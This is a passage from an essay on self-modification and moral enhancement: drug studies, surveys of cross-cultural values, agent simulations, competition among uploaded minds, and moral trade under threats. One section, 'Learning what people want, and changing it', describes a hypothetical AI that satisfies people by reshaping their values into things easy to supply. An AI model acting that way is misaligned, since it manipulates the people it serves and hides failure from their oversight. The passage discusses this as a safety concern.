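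Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious. They think drugs may turn out to be one indispensable method among several, but they don't think drugs would work better than education or good laws.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan reply that our moral psychology is more flexible than that. Some water fleas grow armour only if they detect chemicals from a predator while developing. Similarly, people may become hostile to outsiders mainly when they grow up with threats such as disease, scarcity and violence. If so, making societies safe and prosperous would make people more inclusive without drugs.

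Persson and Savulescu agree that societies have adopted more inclusive principles, but doubt that people's motives have kept up. European Union law requires "full regard" for animal welfare, yet farms in the EU breed and kill billions of animals for food. Few rich countries meet the modest United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. These examples show a gap between what people profess and what they do, but the gap could come from habit and lobbying rather than biology.

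The argument from danger depends more on how much people vary than on what they are like on average. If one person could release a deadly virus, making most people kinder wouldn't be enough. The small citalopram study is discouraging here, because the drug had the least effect on people with little empathy, presumably the ones Persson and Savulescu would most want to change.

### Improving one part at a time

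The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to moral bioenhancement in "Moral Bioenhancement Is Dangerous" because we would probably do it piecemeal. Moral judgment depends on several things, including empathy, a sense of fairness and the ability to reason. If a drug strengthens some of these but not others, the resulting judgments may be worse. For example, a doctor with greatly increased empathy but an ordinary sense of fairness might give a transplant to the frightened patient in front of her, even though someone she has never met needed it more.

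John Harris and Sarah Chan made a similar complaint about citalopram, citing Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane. If he had been more averse to harming people, he might have stayed in his seat. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the evidence concerns harm to innocent people in difficult dilemmas, and doesn't show that the drug would stop anyone from restraining an attacker. Fear, rather than moral scruples, held back the other passengers.

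That deals with Schuringa but not with Agar's general point. A defender of enhancement can say that parents and schools also strengthen some virtues more than others, and we don't stop educating children because of it. Doctors could also make small changes, watch for side effects and adjust several traits together. This seems a reasonable answer for someone whose empathy is so low that nearly everybody would agree it should be raised. It works less well once people go beyond the normal range, because somebody then has to decide the right balance. Ruth might want her sense of fairness to increase along with her empathy, while Owen might be happy for empathy to outweigh fairness.

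### Fragile morals

Fabiano accepts much of the case for enhancement but thinks moral traits are unusually easy to damage. One of his examples is cooperation. People who cooperate closely within their group often compete harder with other groups, and a simulation of early human life suggests the two tendencies could only have evolved together. So a drug that made everyone more cooperative might also make wars more likely.

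A drug could make the outcomes people want conflict more even if it had the same effect on everybody. Suppose Ruth and Owen live in rival towns, and each takes a pill that increases loyalty to their own town. They still have the same kind of values, but these values are agent-relative: each favors their own town, so the outcomes they want conflict more than before. Fabiano doubts that we could simply remove the hostility to outsiders. People who care little about group membership are mostly individualists who care about their own gains, and people who cooperate with everyone are rare.

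His other worry is that a deep change may reinforce itself, as it did for Steve. Limiting Steve to one pill might not solve the problem. Once he is less aggressive, he might also feel less outrage at world poverty and do less about it. He could reverse the change, but he doesn't want to, because outrage now seems to him too much like violence.

The drug experiments hardly test this worry, because none of them had people on the drug decide whether to take more of it permanently. The German patient who asked for a higher voltage came closer, but he wanted to be happier, not more moral. Many people take antidepressants like citalopram for years, which is some evidence that small changes to moral traits needn't lead to ever larger ones. But those patients take the drug to feel less depressed, and they don't choose each dose based on how the last one affected their morals.

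Thomas Douglas has suggested another reply. People who try a mild change and then want a stronger one may have learned something, and we should take their wish as evidence that the stronger change is good. Fabiano answers that the mild change may have biased them. Steve knows what it is like to be less violent, but he has become worse at judging whether anything else matters. Both can be right about different cases. A person who stops drinking may see the benefits of sobriety more clearly, but someone who takes a pill that makes him love sobriety would praise it whatever it was like. Ruth might get some help by asking Owen, as long as he hasn't taken the same pill.

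Fabiano discusses Buchanan's argument that human beings are not so fragile, because evolution has given organisms spare systems that can take over when one fails, and parts that can change without disturbing the rest. Fabiano replies that these protections evolved against familiar threats such as mutation and disease, not against deliberate redesign. He adds that moral traits depend on many connected parts of the brain.

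The evidence from brain damage partly supports each side. The six ventromedial patients had lost much of their social emotion, yet they still rejected harm in every easy case, which suggests that moral judgment is fairly robust. But their judgments had become unusual in the cases where motives conflict, where small differences between people already matter most.

Fabiano still argues in his doctoral thesis that moral enhancement would be extremely desirable if an account of the virtues guided it, so that people kept their traits in balance and remained recognisably themselves. That might prevent Steve's mistake, but it would prevent divergence only if people agreed on the virtues and on how to balance them.

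### Better by whose standard?

Another critic, Skidelsky, argues that a sufficiently radical change would remove the standard for calling it an improvement. When Ruth says she'd be better without her jealousy, she relies on her present idea of a good person. If she replaced that idea too, her new self might be delighted, but that wouldn't show she had improved, because the man who had just taken the murder pill might be delighted too.

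A moral realist can answer that the standard for moral improvement never depended on Ruth, so an edit could make her better or worse without her being able to tell. This keeps the idea of improvement meaningful but doesn't give Ruth a practical way to recognise it, unless she can already find some moral truths.

An anti-realist can answer that Ruth, like Gandhi, should decide by the standards she has now. Fabiano takes roughly this view when he says that we want to be better by our own conception of the good, not by that of enhanced people. This answer makes sense of modest changes, but it also rules out a kind of progress that many people value, in which someone comes to see that their old standards were too narrow, as when a slaveholder comes to see that slavery is wrong and frees the people he enslaved.

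Ruth could try to avoid the problem by changing gradually, judging each edit by the standards she held just before making it and keeping enough of them to judge the next. But Gandhi also had a standard for judging each of his hundred pills, so having one at every step may not be enough to avoid the problem.

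## Do societies hold their members' values together?

Ruth could let other people judge her edits too. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom mentions a safety pact, in which you give people you trust the power to reverse your modifications if they believe your earlier self would have disapproved. Ruth and Owen could give each other that power. Neither could then drift as far as Steve did unless they drifted together.

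Ordinary societies do something similar, though less precisely. Parents, neighbours, employers and courts react when someone's conduct strays too far from what they expect, and most people adjust. If this pressure also pulls people's values back, the argument for divergence loses its most important premise. Nobody has observed a society whose members could edit their motives, but there is good evidence about how similar values are around the world and whether they are converging.

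### What nearly everyone ranks first

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations rank their values. People rated items such as honesty, wealth and social justice as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi then averaged the ratings within ten broad types of value. They had data from adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 teachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

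In all three sets of data, benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to people close to you) came first on average. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone, including outsiders) came next, and power came last. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten ratings with the average of the other nations. The average correlation was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

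The African samples fitted less well, averaging 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. People in all the black African samples rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Some of the adult samples were also narrow. China's consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's consisted of employed white people in one town.

Schwartz and Bardi cite studies in many countries in which people's ratings of their values were related to how they voted, what they studied and whether they cooperated. The ratings therefore seem to reflect values that people act on, even though someone might call honesty important and still cheat.

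They offer a tentative explanation for the shared ranking. Most people resist values that clash with human nature, and parents and teachers discourage values that would disrupt the group. Benevolence ranks first because families can't function without cooperation. Groups also need members who will work and solve problems, and those members will stop contributing unless they can satisfy some of their own desires. If this is right, self-modification would weaken one source of agreement by changing human nature, but parents and teachers would still discourage disruptive values for as long as people needed a group that functioned.

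Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions instead of questionnaires. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven things: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies from every major region. Two of them, and later a coder who didn't know the hypothesis, judged whether the paragraphs presented each behaviour as good or bad.

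Of the 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Researchers have since used software to scan ethnographic records, and they also found most of the seven morals in most societies.

The test was easier to pass than the result suggests, because the coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval of respecting property. The records of a typical society also covered only four or five of the seven behaviours. Still, if a society had despised bravery or loyalty to family, an anthropologist would probably have noticed, so the study is good evidence that nobody lives by anything like Street's reversed list of judgements.

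People who agree about all seven morals can still come into conflict, because each person's loyalty is to their own group. The list of seven is also incomplete. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which seems to underlie many people's rules about purity. Someone may feel as sure that homosexuality is wrong as that theft is wrong, though people agree much less about homosexuality.

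### Australia and Pakistan

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents between them. Forty of the questions about values had appeared in every round. To see whether countries are diverging on a question, one can measure how widely their average answers are spread.

The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience, rising 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

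*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* contrasts this trend with the idea that modernisation, like radiation, affects New Guinea and Burkina Faso in similar ways. Canada and Hong Kong also fit that idea badly. Income per person in both places doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

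The set of countries in the survey has changed over time, which could have produced a false trend. But the spread also grew among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. All of that growth came between the 1990s and the 2000s, so the divergence may be slowing.

Neighbouring countries became more alike. Disagreement within countries rose in some places and fell in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agreed most with each other also tended to differ most from the rest of the world. Examples include Sweden and Norway, as well as China and Ghana, whose values are quite different. We would expect this if societies pull their members toward a local average rather than a global one. This pull can fail, as in the United States, where opinions on political issues moved further apart between 1988 and 2024, mostly after 2008.

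These findings can all be true together because they measure different things. Suppose people in two countries rate three values out of 10, using invented numbers.

| | Helping family | Freedom to divorce | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, 1980s | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Country A, 2020s | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Country B, both decades | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The gap over divorce triples, from 1 point to 3. But both countries still rank the values in the same order, and the correlation between their ratings falls only from 0.99 to 0.88, which would count as strong agreement in Schwartz and Bardi's study. The measure that Curry and colleagues used wouldn't change, because people in both countries approve of helping family throughout.

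### Why did people come to agree?

Values have clearly converged on some questions. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and most undemocratic governments pretend to be democratic, which Forethought says would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. Forethought's essay considers several possible causes, some of which would survive self-modification better than others.

Moral progress may have happened because people became better educated and found better arguments. Education and argument would keep working as long as people kept the motives that moral arguments appeal to. But Forethought points out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do these things, and someone could design digital workers who never complain and enjoy their servitude. If employers could press human workers to edit themselves in the same way,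 there might be nobody left to object.

Liberal values may instead have spread because societies that held them grew richer. That cause would probably weaken if machines did nearly all the work, since a government that doesn't need educated and willing workers has less economic reason to treat people well. The example of Canada and Hong Kong also suggests that wealth alone doesn't bring values together.

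Some convergence came from pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, or when Britain pushed other countries to abolish the slave trade. Self-modification could make such pressure much more effective. For example, a nineteenth-century Mormon who could change his own desires could have stopped wanting a second wife within a week of the church giving up polygamy. But pressure works on people who want approval or need to trade, and self-modification would let people delete the wish for approval. Self-modification might therefore keep most people's values close together while leaving a few people completely unaffected by the pressure.

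Finally, modern values may owe a lot to which societies happened to become powerful. Forethought suggests that values today might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Self-modification wouldn't weaken this influence, and it could make the result permanent if a victorious government edited its subjects. Their values would then converge almost completely on whatever the government preferred.

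Past convergence in values was not necessarily progress. As Forethought says, people with modern values will naturally approve of a history that led to those values. But a total utilitarian might regret the decline of large families, because if American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people would now be enjoying life in the United States.

### Copying the neighbours' motives

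Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation, in which agents tended toward a cooperative state, is the most direct attempt to study social pressure among people who can change their motives. In the standard version, 100 agents go through 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten games with random partners, and each game gives both players a payoff. An agent's satisfaction depends on how it weighs the two payoffs:

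satisfaction = (weight on self × own payoff) + (weight on other × partner's payoff).

Suppose an agent gets 4 and its partner gets 2. The table uses simple weights to illustrate how satisfied different agents would be.

| Orientation | Weight on self | Weight on other | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prosocial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Competitor | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
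| Sadomasochist | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |

Agents in the model can be mixtures of these. After each round, an agent compares itself with others and moves part of the way toward a more successful one. If the imitation rate is r, its new weights are (1 − r) times its old weights plus r times the other agent's. For example, if an agent that is 20% prosocial copies one that is 70% prosocial at a rate of 0.1, it becomes 25% prosocial. Weights also have a small chance of changing at random.

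Agents could judge another agent's success by how satisfied it was or by how good its results looked by their own standards. The choice made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the agents' standards were usually fairly similar.

When Sandberg and Fabiano let the agents play random games and removed none of them, the population settled into one of two states. The agents wanted either good results for everyone or bad results for everyone, themselves included. Both states are stable because all the agents can be satisfied at once. Competitors can't be, because with the weights in the table, any result that satisfies one dissatisfies the other by the same amount.

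The sadomasochistic state nearly always became unstable when the simulation replaced the agents with the lowest 5% of payoffs with agents whose motives were typically human. When it replaced only about 1%, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic figure is below 5% and quite possibly below 1%, because few people in developed countries die of poverty. On that estimate, cooperation would not be secure if agents could adopt any kind of motive. Cooperation was much safer when agents could change only how individualistic or prosocial they were.

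Cooperation was also less stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Populations alternated between mostly cooperating and mostly cheating. Sometimes average satisfaction fell as cooperation rose, because agents that had adapted to a hostile society disliked the friendlier one, even though it gave them higher payoffs.

More imitation wasn't always better, because when agents copied each other quickly, a few orientations dominated the population. Such a uniform society can cooperate very reliably, but when cheats arrive, no subgroup knows how to resist them.

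Sandberg and Fabiano also considered an agent that looks ahead and judges each possible change by its current values, as Gandhi does with the murder pill. Among people with typical human motives, an individualist gets higher payoffs by becoming more prosocial, because others then cooperate with it more profitably. An altruist would do more good by its own standards if it also considered its own payoff. A prosocial agent has no reason to change. This is a better argument for convergence than the one from imitation, because agents with different starting points reach similar motives by each following their own values. But like Ben's reasons for honesty, it applies only while the agents need other people.

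Much of the convergence in the main simulation is built into its rules. An agent that copies another moves closer to it by definition, and replacing the poorest agents with typical humans pulls the population back toward ordinary motives. Replacing them with copies of random agents gave similar averages but more variety. No agent in the model behaves like Steve, who kept taking pills without first looking at how his neighbours were doing.

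### Survival of the busiest

A population's values can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people with certain motives multiply faster. Suppose one uploaded person in a hundred cares only about work, and such people multiply 10% faster than everyone else each generation. After 50 generations they are 54% of the population, and after 100, 99%.

Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In one scenario, uploaded people save effort by hiring outside programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their decisions. Those who keep doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The society that results could be rich and complex, but with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, people remain conscious but no longer enjoy jokes, love, sport or music, because endless dull work pays better.

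He argues that we have no strong reason to expect evolution to keep producing things we value, though he doesn't predict that either outcome will happen. People can now afford pastimes that don't help them reproduce, partly because the economy has long grown faster than the population. But uploaded people could copy themselves almost instantly. If their numbers doubled every few days, average income could fall to the bare cost of running a mind, and anyone who took an afternoon off to play the piano might not earn enough to survive.

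Music and jokes might last if they were useful as signals. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a display that only a healthy bird can grow, and human art may partly work in the same way. Bostrom replies that advanced minds could hire an auditor to inspect their qualities directly, just as a bank checks a customer's wealth by asking for statements, not by looking at their watch.

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares people with a strand of viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman studied in 1967. Spiegelman kept moving the RNA to new dishes full of the materials it needed to copy itself. Because it no longer had to do anything else, the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala thinks people keep their human traits because the limits of their bodies, minds and surroundings make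 those traits useful. He expects that if technology removed enough of those limits, minds without the traits would outcompete minds that kept them.

Spiegelman's RNA was rewarded only for copying, but people live largely among other people, who can pass laws and choose whom to deal with. Bostrom suggests that a society could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a single power at the highest level of world organisation, could do it. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

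Sotala doubts that any of this would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually. Bostrom is more hopeful but concedes that a singleton might be permanent and oppressive. Values would probably diverge less in either of these futures than in Ruth and Owen's. Competition would make surviving minds alike in whatever helped them win, and a singleton would favour the kinds of mind it was set up to protect.

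Competition might also favour better values. Forethought discusses the possibility that patient people will gradually gain most of the world's wealth. Suppose Ann and Joan each have a million dollars. Ann spends most of her returns, so her fortune grows by 1% a year. Joan cares as much about the happiness of people in future centuries as about her own, so she saves more, and her fortune grows by 4% a year. After 100 years, Ann has $2.7 million and Joan has about $50 million.

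But a man who wants the largest possible statue of himself in a thousand years' time has as much reason to save as Joan does, so the wealthiest people might have nothing in common except patience. Patient people's savings might also grow too slowly to influence the most important questions about the future, if people permanently settle those in the next few decades. Joan's advantage might not last either, because people like Ann could edit themselves to be patient too.

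### Learning what people want, and changing it

Some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safe by having them learn what people value and then provide it. But people's values depend partly on what they read, whom they talk to and how they grow up, and a widely used system would influence all of these. Such a system could therefore meet its goal by first making people want things that are easy to supply.

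Gandhi's reason for refusing the murder pill offers no protection here, because the system's goal of giving people what they want would stay the same while their wants changed. They might not complain, since by then they would want what they were getting.

Anything so widely used affects its users somehow, so instructing the system to leave people's values alone wouldn't solve the problem. Its designers could tell it to follow the values people held just before such systems existed, but that would preserve the prejudices of the time, and those people wouldn't have had considered views about uploading or editing motives. A compromise would be to allow values to change but penalize large departures from the starting point, though someone would still have to decide how large the penalty should be.

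If the system could only talk to people, it might change their values about as much as schools and religions have, or more if it became unusually persuasive. With genetic changes and brain implants, it could change their values almost without limit. A single system serving everyone might make people's values more alike. If Ruth and Owen had separate systems that found different easy ways to please them, their values could diverge even if neither chose an edit.

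### A bargain over two hundred stars

People who can't agree about morality can still bargain. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that people make because their moral views differ. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

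The gains could be much larger between people like Joan and Mina. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each owns 100 stars. Joan wants to fill hers with happy beings. One method produces 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering per star, and a safer method produces 9 units of happiness and 0.01 of suffering. Joan subtracts suffering from happiness, so she slightly prefers the first method, by 9 to 8.99. Mina cares only about suffering and would leave her own stars empty. She offers to let Joan use them if Joan uses the safer method on all 200 stars.

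| | Happiness | Suffering | Joan's score | Mina's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −100 |
| Deal | 1,800 | 2 | 1,798 | −2 |

Joan could score 1,800 if she owned everything, and Mina could score 0 if she owned everything. The deal gives each of them nearly as much as owning everything would, although their values are as far apart as before.

The deal works because Joan barely minds which method she uses. If two people each want as much as possible of very different things, and no combination suits them both, they can do little better than keep their own stars. Forethought notes that timing also matters. A bargain made while Ruth and Owen still mostly wanted comfort could give them almost everything they wanted, while a later one would have to reconcile her desire for cathedrals with his desire for forests.

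Trade also requires that people can trust each other's promises and that no one can take what they want by force. Forethought thinks advanced AI could help by finding good deals and making contracts nobody can break. Even then, a majority could vote to ban something that only a minority values. For example, Mina might join a majority that bans Joan's project.

Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Ben, the egoist, doesn't care about suffering and says he'll create 500 units of it unless Mina gives him her stars. If she gives in, she has nothing left to offer Joan, who goes back to her usual method. If Mina refuses and Ben carries out the threat, there will be 502 units of suffering instead of 2. Either way, Mina is worse off than if Ben had never existed.

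Forethought argues that if bad things count for more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to people who are more willing. Laws against threats would help, but it isn't obvious that every group would accept them.

Self-modification could make Ben's threat more credible. Creating the suffering would leave him worse off, so Mina might reasonably think he was bluffing. He could answer by giving himself a strong desire for revenge and letting her inspect it. She could protect herself by making herself unable to give in to threats, as long as he found out before he committed himself. If both made their changes before either had seen the other's, Mina would refuse and Ben would carry out his threat.
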